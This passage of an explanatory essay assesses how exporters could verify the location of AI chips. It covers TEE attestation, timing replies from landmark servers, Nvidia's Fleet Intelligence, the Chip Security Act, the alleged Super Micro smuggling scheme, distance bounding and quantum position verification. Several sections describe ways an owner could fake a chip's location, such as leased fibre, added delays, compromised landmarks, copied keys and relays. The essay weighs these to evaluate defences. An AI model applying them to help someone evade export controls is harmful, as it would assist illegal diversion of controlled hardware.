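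The team built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they compared that fully supported both rented servers and ordinary confidential virtual machines with the necessary Intel features. They ran each operation 500 times and estimated that a complete check takes about 0.6 seconds. That estimate fits ordinary virtual machines, where the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, the Intel report 0.05 and the comparison 0.2. A check on a rented server could take nearly 1.9 seconds, adding the same comparison time to about 0.55 seconds for a physical TPM and the 1.1 seconds the Intel report took on a local server. Either delay is acceptable for a check made once per session.

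The design's assumptions restrict it more than the delay does. The cloud provider must protect its servers from tampering, issue TPM certificates correctly, and erase sensitive keys when hardware leaves the building. The design assumes that concern for its reputation will keep the provider honest. In the version for ordinary virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the customer depends on the provider's honesty rather than on the sealed key.

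DCEA also assumes that nobody can forge an Intel report, and the paper's formal proof relies on this. Someone with a stolen Intel key could in principle write the hash of a data-centre server's TPM key into a forged report. So a cautious verifier would also check that the processor identified in the Intel report belongs to the provider.

The prototype does not cover GPUs, and AMD's processors lack the running measurements the design needs. Arm has a suitable design, but the authors knew of no commercial hardware that used it.

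### Lists of approved machines

A provider can help with the processor check by publishing or signing a list of its machines. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, described earlier, for example, the verifier checks that the provider has endorsed the identifier in the processor's report. This is simpler than DCEA, but it does not show whether the hypervisor is sound. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that neither scheme is enough by itself. They also co-wrote the DCEA paper, so their comparison is not independent.

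They also note that, under both schemes, a dishonest data-centre operator could move an approved server to another building, where it would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. Shorter endorsements would reduce this period, but only if someone confirmed before each renewal that the server was still in its original building.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how cloud companies already sign some of this information. Microsoft's Azure certifies that a virtual machine's TPM key belongs to Azure, but the processor's own report measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system. Amazon signs reports for its Nitro system, which does not encrypt memory. Google did not sign a statement linking a TDX or SEV-SNP report to its data centres, although Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach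 note that it certifies its virtual TPMs. Secret Network uses Azure's signature to admit servers automatically, while servers hosted elsewhere must be on an approved list or win a vote.

A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, is building a registry for cases where the hosting company cannot or will not sign anything. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced that they would work on it together when they responded to TEE.fail. The project plans three levels of assurance:

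| Level | How it works | Status when the essay appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | DCEA links the virtual machine to the provider's TPM | Not in use |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Not in use |

Anyone could submit a report to the project's website for checking, but no one could search the promised public log of approved hardware. A customer therefore had to trust the website's answer and the people who had inspected the machine. The essay's author, whose company uses TEEs, considers the project a useful start but says inspecting processors one by one will not work at large scale.

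## Estimating a chip's location from response time

An exporter who cannot send inspectors to every server can instead measure how long a GPU takes to answer a request from one of the landmark servers, whose locations are known. Signals take time to travel, so a GPU that answers within a few milliseconds must be fairly close to the landmark server that sent the request.

### The distance formula

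A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip includes the nonce in a signed reply, which nobody could have prepared in advance, and the server stops the clock when the reply arrives. The measured time covers the journey out, the chip's processing and the journey back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

If the reply takes 12 milliseconds (ms) and the server counts the processing time as zero, the signal had 6 ms to travel each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,800 km away. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,200 km.

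Only the 1,800 km figure is a strict bound, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The 1,200 km figure assumes that the signal stayed in fibre, but an owner could send it part of the way by radio or by laser links between satellites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the fibre speed. Brass and Aarne doubt that such shortcuts are practical, since switching between fibre and radio takes time, but suggest using the vacuum speed if the shortcuts become a serious concern.

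### What signing time costs

Counting the processing time as zero is safe, but it makes the circle larger than necessary. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the radius at vacuum speed, or 100 km at fibre speed. The server can safely subtract that time only if the chip cannot possibly sign any faster. If it subtracted 1 ms and the owner found a way to sign in 0.2 ms, the chip could be up to 120 km outside the calculated circle.

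The method doesn't work with signatures as slow as those of the TPMs that Parno studied, because an unknown half-second delay adds 75,000 km to the radius, nearly twice the Earth's circumference.

An implementation plan with no listed author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has the chip identify itself before the timing starts by using its certificate to set up an encrypted connection with the landmark. The landmark then times short messages, or pings, over that connection. Most GPUs cannot run this exchange themselves, so the server's CPU must do it for them. The plan requires the CPU to pass on only messages that the GPU has signed, since otherwise the landmark might be timing the CPU. But if the GPU signs every ping, the measurement again includes its signing time.

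A millisecond of delay matters most when a chip is near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip in Gdańsk is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need to receive the chip's reply within 0.67 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. That is the time light takes to travel the 200 km round trip in a vacuum.

### Using several landmark servers

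The response time to one landmark places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and with several landmarks the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 2,000 km apart and each gets a reply in 8 ms. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip is within 1,200 km of both. Each circle is 2,400 km across, but the overlap is only 400 km wide and about 1,330 km long. A third landmark could shrink the overlap further.

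A single landmark close to the chip may be more useful than several distant ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building secure modules into AI hardware, notes that a very close landmark can make the measurement very precise. The landmark could be another device of the same kind. The chip could also measure the landmark's response time itself and report only that the chip is in a permitted area, so the owner would not have to reveal even its rough location.

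Brass and Aarne estimate that checking that chips are outside restricted countries would take at most several dozen landmarks. Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each major city or small region. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests renting servers from cloud companies as landmarks, preferably in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because private networks in between can add delay.

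### Slow replies and silence

A fast reply shows that whatever holds the chip's key is near the landmark. A slow reply may still come from nearby, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km because it went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A 356 ms round trip gives a strict bound of over 53,000 km, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

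A missing response is just as hard to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be switched off, behind a firewall or in a data centre with no internet connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. It therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

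Response time can show that a chip is not in a restricted location, but it cannot prove that anyone smuggled the chip. Brass and Aarne propose a time limit for replies. If a chip misses the limit, the authorities should investigate, because they cannot rule out that it is in a restricted location. A sudden change in a chip's usual response time might also suggest that someone has moved it, though the data centre may instead have changed its network connection.

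### Accuracy and false alarms

In one example, Brass and Aarne imagine a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. They use measured one-way times from each city to a landmark in Osaka and convert them to distances at fibre speed. The last column of this table adds the strict bound:

| Chip's true location | One-way time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed |
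|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the circles are calculated at fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because its circle does not reach China, while the Shanghai chip needs investigation because its circle covers both Japan and China. At vacuum speed, however, the Tokyo chip's circle just reaches Shanghai, so its honest owner also fails the check. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve this problem.

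After some experiments with real response times, Brass and Aarne roughly estimated that chips fairly close to a landmark might answer too slowly in more than half of cases if the limit were based on the speed of light in a vacuum. This is not a measured error rate. They call these results false negatives, though for the chip's owner they would be false alarms.

There is little evidence from GPUs themselves. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on H100s, but give no figures for its accuracy or false alarms. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) comes closer to a published test. It describes locating a rented cloud machine by drawing circles around known internet servers, based on response times and the speed of light. The circles ruled out nine of 11 decoy sites around the world, but not the true one. However, the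 researchers timed the cloud machine rather than a reply signed by its GPU.

One of the 169 servers that responded in that test seemed to get an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong. The researchers discarded it by finding the location consistent with the most servers. A strict bound on location is therefore only as reliable as the server's recorded location.

Work on ordinary internet computers has produced more precise results. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500. Another study got similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. These networks are denser than Brass and Aarne's few dozen landmarks because locating a machine takes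 more measurements than showing that it is outside a particular country.

Calibration provides the extra precision but loses the certainty of the strict bound. In the unsigned plan, the landmarks ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region, and a curve is then fitted to cover about 95% of the measurements. A chip whose owner has a faster connection than those used for calibration could appear closer than it is. Congestion can only add delay, so each landmark reduces its effect by sending about 20 pings and using the fastest reply.

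If even 1% of a million honest chips failed the check, investigators would have 10,000 cases to look into. The plan suggests flagging a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. This would remove errors caused by temporary network congestion, but not those caused by a permanently indirect route. O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy near restricted countries, false alarms and expansion to millions of chips among the unsolved problems.

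### Cost estimates

Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimate that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 40 landmarks would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate much higher costs, with firmware development under $1 million and landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, but that report contains no such annual cost, and its $1 million covers the whole system. At $6,500 each, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 landmarks and $12.5 million for more than 1,900. Avellar and Grunewald might be assuming a much denser network, but they do not say how many landmarks it would have.

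Either amount is small compared with a large chipmaker's profits, as they point out. But neither includes the cost of investigating false alarms, which could exceed the cost of the servers.

### Why satellite positioning is weaker

A GPS receiver can find its position to within 3 to 100 metres, far more precisely than a landmark network can. But it calculates that position from the signals it receives, and a signature on its report identifies the receiver without showing whether those signals were real.

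Civilian GPS signals have no encryption, so someone nearby can transmit false ones. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration that cost about $200. In another, researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. False GPS signals would not defeat the strict timing bound, because they cannot make a distant chip's reply travel faster than light.

GPS would also be awkward to use in a data centre, where metal and radio interference block satellite signals. Receivers that resist false signals usually need several antennas or other extra hardware, and encrypted GPS is for military use.

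Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast a signal that receivers can authenticate. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests adding it as a check at data centres near borders, if owners agree to install antennas. But authenticating the signal does not show where the antenna is, and Brass and Aarne warn that even encrypted signals might be vulnerable to replay. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility that satellites could replace the internet as the link for location checks, but leave open whether that would be secure and affordable.

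### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data about the server, the GPUs and their connections, including power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia is releasing the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

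The agent also sends the GPUs' attestation reports to Nvidia's remote verifier, daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore does not cryptographically check the identity of the H100, a Hopper GPU, even though the chip can produce attestation reports.

Nvidia's product announcement says customers can group servers by physical or cloud location, but it describes no way of measuring that location. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The official expected it to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services do.

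That description suggests an estimate rather than a strict bound. For a strict bound, Nvidia would have to time a reply that only the GPU's key could produce and convert the time to a distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. Neither account makes clear whether the GPU signs the replies that Nvidia times. If it doesn't, the delay shows only how far away the agent is, and the owner controls the server it runs on.

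On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the rule applies to companies specialising in AI computing, often called neoclouds, and that the data will support US Commerce Department audits. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for providers that refuse.

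The requirement will not reach everyone who might have a smuggled chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee three days later that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer". A buyer that far down the chain may have no contract with Nvidia and no reason to install the agent. The requirement could be more useful against a cloud provider that has a contract, because Nvidia could respond to missing data by inspecting the site or stopping sales.

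### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require checks on exported chips, but those checks would not necessarily involve timing the chips' replies. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The clause does not specify an accuracy or a maximum false-alarm rate.

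The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman, who notes that she has no legal background, counts about four options, including ping-based location checks and periodic site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and any one would be enough. She objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner might have time to move equipment beforehand.

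Avellar and Grunewald quote a different wording, which calls for "mechanisms that implement location verification". This wording seems to leave less room for alternatives and may come from another version of the bill. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill. Foster said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the safeguards, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in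 March 2026.

Both positions could be partly right. Nvidia can probably add a timed reply to its newer chips without much difficulty, but nobody has published evidence that it would work reliably near borders or for millions of chips.

Rehman expected the final text of the annual defence bill, which may include the act, to come in December 2026. On 4 December, The Korea Times reported that the act had support from both parties but was still before Congress.

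## Giving a false location when the cryptography holds

An exporter can get a chip's location wrong because someone forged a signature, or because the exporter drew a false conclusion from genuine signatures. These two failures need different remedies.

TEE.fail is a case of forgery, because verifiers accepted reports that Chuang and colleagues had signed with a stolen Intel key. The manufacturer can respond by revoking the key, if it can tell which key was stolen, or by designing chips that protect their keys better.

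Now suppose an exporter has sold chip 0417 to a company in Gdańsk and times its replies from a landmark server there. Ordinary internet traffic from Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, takes an indirect route and needs 15 ms for the round trip, so the exporter accepts any reply that arrives within 5 ms. The owner moves the chip to Kaliningrad and leases a direct optical fibre to Gdańsk. The signal needs 1 ms for the round trip and the chip takes 1 ms to sign, so the reply arrives after 2 ms. (Apart from the distance and the speed of light in fibre, these figures are invented.)

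The chip is genuine, its key has never left it, and the nonce and signature are correct, yet the exporter wrongly concludes that the chip is in Gdańsk. The exporter has to change the time limit, because revoking the key would make a genuine chip fail attestation without fixing the location check. None of the works discussed here reports anyone faking a GPU's location this way.

### Which deceptions need a copied key

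An owner who has copied a chip's attestation key can leave a computer with the copy at the permitted site and run the chip anywhere. The landmark then correctly measures the distance to that computer instead of the chip. This deception is also partly a forgery, since the chip did not make the signatures. It is the only deception described here that requires extracting a key, which carries the costs and risks covered earlier.

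Leasing a faster link requires only money. Brass and Aarne's IAPS report puts the price of dark fibre, spare optical cable that its owners rent out, at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. Most research on locating computers assumes that nobody will lease a faster link, and Brass and Aarne found no calculation of how far one could shift an estimate. Where landmarks are unevenly spread, faster replies might move the estimate towards the densest group of landmarks and make it look more certain. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum prevents faster links from shifting the estimate, but many chips reporting their true location would fail the check.

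An owner can also slow replies down. In a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works best over short distances. To make a chip in South Africa appear to be in Canada, the owner would have to delay the replies to each landmark by a different amount, because a uniform delay long enough to cover both countries would look suspicious. A fixed time limit defeats both kinds of delay, since a slow reply fails the check.

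A compromised landmark can report any response time the attacker chooses. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Under the strict distance bound, a single compromised landmark might be enough to fake a location. Suppose a chip is in Shanghai and a compromised landmark in Tokyo reports a reply within 1 ms. An uncompromised landmark in Osaka gets a slow reply, which shows only that the chip is within 7,272 km of Osaka. That circle includes Tokyo, so it doesn't contradict the false report. The exporter could require two landmarks near the permitted site to agree. But the landmarks close to a hostile country are the most useful for precision and also the easiest for its agents to reach.

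The simplest deception is to stop answering and offer a harmless explanation, such as hardware failure. An exporter can compare the number of claimed failures with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre that physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, so 1,000 claimed failures would be hard to believe. This comparison doesn't help if the owner says the GPUs are still in their boxes.

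### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with a scheme that allegedly relied on that kind of explanation. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the men had servers sent on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

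To hide this, the men allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers. Some were in a rented warehouse when Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

The alleged deception also involved false documents and impersonation. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's inspection to December 2025 and describes allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

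Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then. Sun admitted obstructing justice and conspiring to evade export controls, smuggle goods and defraud US authorities, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. The details about the replicas have not yet been tested at trial.

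A sticker identifies a server only if nobody has moved the sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result by having a powered-on chip attest itself. A replica would fail the second check immediately because it has no key to sign the inspector's nonce with. They also recommend checking visitors' and staff members' credentials against names submitted in advance and looking for signs that someone has moved the stickers.

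The inspector would still have to guard against a relay, in which a more elaborate replica contains a small computer that forwards the nonce to the real server in China. If that server were 3,000 km away, the reply would take at least 20 ms longer than one from a chip in the same room. The inspector could look for that delay, or disconnect the machine from every network first. Neither precaution would work if the owner had copied the chip's key into the replica. In that case, the inspector could give the GPU a calculation too large for a small computer to finish in time.

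Using landmarks to time chips' replies would not have exposed the alleged scheme unless the exporter also had a rule for chips that didn't reply. A buyer can explain missing replies by saying its data centre isn't ready. An exporter could require every chip to reply within, say, 60 days of delivery and inspect the site if many did not.

### Distance bounding

A landmark that times a signature also times the chip's calculations, which enlarges the circle. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this by timing only a very simple operation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* cites a paper on them that the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented in 1993. A common version works like this:

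1. The chip chooses a list of secret random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to them, which stops it from changing them later.
2. The landmark sends a random bit and starts its clock. The chip compares this with its first secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The landmark stops its clock and repeats this for each secret bit.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. Nobody times this step.

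A simple circuit can compare two bits within a few nanoseconds, and each nanosecond adds only 15 cm to the radius. If the chip is too far away, it can reply in time only by guessing the landmark's bit before it arrives, and each guess has an even chance of being wrong. The chance of guessing correctly 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion.

The method fails if the owner can read the secret bits before the timed exchange. The owner could send them to a computer next to the landmark, which would answer on time, and the distant chip would sign the record afterwards. The owner would not need to extract the attestation key from the chip. To prevent this, a GPU would have to perform the exchange in protected hardware instead of leaving it to the server's CPU. The method's precision would also be wasted on the ordinary internet, where indirect routes add whole milliseconds.

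### Why two accomplices can appear to be one device

Timing has a more basic limit if the device being located has no secret key. Suppose landmarks A and B are 600 km apart and are checking that a device is halfway between them, and that all signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

1. At the same moment, A sends the number 5 and B sends the number 8, and both ask for the sum. A device at the midpoint would receive both numbers after 1 ms, and its answer, 13, would reach both landmarks after 2 ms.
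2. There is no device at the midpoint. One accomplice waits 100 km from A and another 100 km from B. Each copies the number from the nearer landmark and forwards the copy to the other accomplice.
3. The accomplice near B has the 8 after 0.33 ms and the 5 after 1.67 ms. It sends 13 to B, which receives it after exactly 2 ms. The accomplice near A does the same for A.

Both landmarks get the right answer at the right time. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, explain that attackers can in principle always defeat timing checks that use ordinary signals in this way. More landmarks would only require more accomplices. However, the accomplices have to be inside an elongated region around the landmarks, because otherwise their answers would arrive too late.

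The trick works because anyone can add 5 and 8. If the answer had to be a signature from chip 0417, neither accomplice could produce it without the chip's key. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a location check that relies on a well-protected key. But if the owner has copied the key, computers near several landmarks could use the copies to make the chip appear to be anywhere between them.

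### Quantum position verification

Quantum position verification tries to locate a device without a secret key. It uses the fact that nobody can copy the state of a photon, a particle of light, the way the accomplices copied the numbers 5 and 8.

In the design by Kavuri and colleagues, landmark A keeps one photon of an entangled pair and sends the other to the device. Measurements on entangled photons give linked results. The two landmarks' challenges together determine which of two measurements the device makes, and the device returns the result to both landmarks.

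In the earlier example, the accomplice near B could hold the photon. After 1.67 ms, it would know which measurement to make and could answer B on time, but its answer would reach A only after 3.33 ms. Without the photon, the accomplice near A would have to guess.

A Bell test detects the guessing. In a textbook version, two separated parties each receive a random bit and return a bit. They win if they return different bits when both received a 1, and matching bits otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, but about 85% with it. Kavuri and colleagues use a related test that scores each trial and multiplies the scores. Attackers covered by the proof cannot average more than 1 per trial, so their chance of reaching the required product of 2⁶⁴ is at most 1 in 2⁶⁴.

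The experiment was run in and around a US government laboratory in 2024. The landmarks were 195 metres apart, and the system ran about 250,000 trials a second. When attackers were assumed to have no entanglement of their own, a check took two minutes and the honest device passed 224 of 232 times. When they were assumed to have a very small amount, a check took four minutes and the device passed 102 of 103 times. To pass, the device had to be inside a volume about 4.5 times smaller than an ordinary timing protocol with the same delays could have established.

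These results depend on assumptions about the attackers. Unconditional security is impossible against attackers who share entanglement, and they could break the version the team built with two pairs of particles as entangled as those from the experiment's own source. The team proved that longer challenges make this harder. With 999 bits in each challenge, attackers with fewer than eight quantum bits would need more than 120 operations to break the scheme. The landmarks must also be secure, have known positions and keep accurate time.

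A quantum check could not easily replace a GPU's key. It shows that a device capable of the measurement is in a certain place, but not that the device is chip 0417 or is connected to it. The exporter would still have to bind the GPU to the quantum device, which is the same binding problem as before. The equipment is also specialised, and over longer distances the landmarks would need unobstructed radio or laser links to the device.

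### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel built a prototype of their proposed system for identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics. In small-scale tests, it recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but a national system would have to distinguish thousands of GPUs of the same model. If that system wrongly accepted one GPU in 1,000, someone with 10,000 other GPUs would have about ten that could pass for a missing one.

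*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a fingerprint based on how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to read from different parts of its memory. On one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 170 of these units, the typical reading varied by only 0.025% during six hours at full load. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000, a different model, without error. The paper relies on earlier research for distinguishing GPUs of the same model.

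The measurements also reveal the type of GPU. An H200's units fall into two groups of 66 and a B200's into two groups of 74, while the older V100's units do not split this way. A customer who paid for a B200 could therefore detect a cheaper substitute.

The same paper combines the fingerprint with network timing. In a larger test than the one described earlier, timing from 168 reference servers placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. Timing from the nearest server placed the chip within 79 km of that server, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. If they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would be about 118 km.

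The paper argues that the fingerprint prevents relays because a GPU in another machine would give different measurements. That is true only if the measurements are fresh. An owner who controls the server might record them once and replay them from the permitted site, without stealing any key. The timed reply cannot include a new fingerprint because measuring a whole B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for light to travel 375,000 km and back. The paper's guarantee covers only cooperative hosts, which suits a cloud customer checking an honest provider better than an exporter checking a suspected smuggler.

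### Registries, return requests and inspections

A registry records each chip's identifier, its owner and where it should be. According to Brass and Aarne, this makes large-scale deception much harder, because a cheater who relies on delays or faster links would need many chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of their true location. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, already holds export records, but according to Avellar and Grunewald these cover cumulative shipments rather than the chips currently at each site. A complete registry would also need cooperation from foreign governments and from companies that resell the chips.

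With a registry, BIS could ask owners to send in particular chips for inspection at short notice. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS chooses serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff check the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. BIS could start in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

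An organised smuggler might fly a single chip back before the deadline, so meeting the deadline does not prove that the chip had been in the country. Staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and attestation would again be the stronger check.

Random selection works well against large-scale diversion. This table shows the chance of choosing at least one missing chip, assuming that the exporter chooses freely from a large stock and that the owner cannot substitute another chip:

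| Share of chips missing | 20 chips requested | 100 chips requested | 300 chips requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same figures apply to an inspector who chooses chips to power on and attest. Inspection avoids shipping and gives the owner less time to bring chips back, but the inspector has to travel to the site. Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and suggest keeping them for risky exports or suspicious timing results. Video inspections cost less, but an owner might use AI to generate a false feed. An auditor can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

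### Whether imperfect checks deter smugglers

Supporters of these checks accept that determined cheaters can get around them. Brass and Aarne compare location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. They expect even an insecure check to deter an ordinary company that fears discovery, and probably also a shell company willing to spend money but needing to stay hidden. A hostile state might not care about discovery, but it would still have to build and maintain the deception, and one mistake could expose its suppliers.

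How much the checks raise a smuggler's costs depends on the method of deception. At Brass and Aarne's highest price, a leased fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost about $1.4 million a year. Split across 10,000 GPUs, that is $140 per GPU a year, which is little for chips that might cost $30,000 each. Opening GPUs to extract their keys adds a cost for every chip. The checks are therefore a weak deterrent if the exporter uses a generous time limit that one fast link can meet, and a stronger one if it adds random requests that the owner has to satisfy separately for each chip.

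The Semiconductor Industry Association calls tracking requirements "untested," which is largely fair. Even Avellar and Grunewald, who rate timing checks as highly effective, cite only one rudimentary trial on GPUs. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports that industry leaders doubt location tracking would fully stop the illicit trade. Supporters could agree, since they claim only that tracking would make smuggling harder.

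Nvidia responded to the Super Micro charges by calling existing enforcement "rigorous and effective", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Nvidia also said it gives diverted systems no service or support. The arrests are some evidence for its view, but if the allegations are true, enforcement came after servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had reached China. Losing support makes a server less useful over time but doesn't stop it from working.

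Location checks could also give attackers new targets. Each chip would need extra software to answer requests from outside, and somebody would have to protect the landmarks. The danger would be greater if regulators adopted another idea Brass and Aarne discuss, slowing or shutting down chips that fail the check. An attacker who took over such a system might be able to disable honest customers' GPUs. Regulators could avoid this added danger by using the results only to decide which owners to investigate.

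## What cryptographers prove about attestation protocols

An exporter can be wrong about a chip's location even when every signature is sound. Cryptographers study the narrower question of whether a protocol lets an attacker get a false report accepted without breaking the signatures. Ordinary testing cannot settle this, because an attacker may combine messages in an order nobody thought to test. In formal protocol analysis, researchers write the protocol and the attacker as rules and state a property that should always hold. A program then searches for a sequence of events that violates that property.

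### A protocol written as rules

The exchange with chip 0417 needs only three rules:

1. A verifier creates a new nonce, n, and sends it over the network.
2. A chip that receives a nonce signs it together with its measurement, m, and sends back the result.
3. A verifier accepts a report from chip D if D's key signed it and it contains the nonce that the verifier sent.

The attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and resend any message. They can also build new messages from what they have learned, but they cannot sign as D without D's key.

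The property is that if verifier V accepts chip D's report with nonce n and measurement m, then D signed n and m after V sent n. In near-formal notation, for every V, D, n and m:

Accept(V, D, n, m) at time 3 ⇒ Send(V, n) at time 1 and Sign(D, n, m) at time 2, where time 1 < time 2 < time 3

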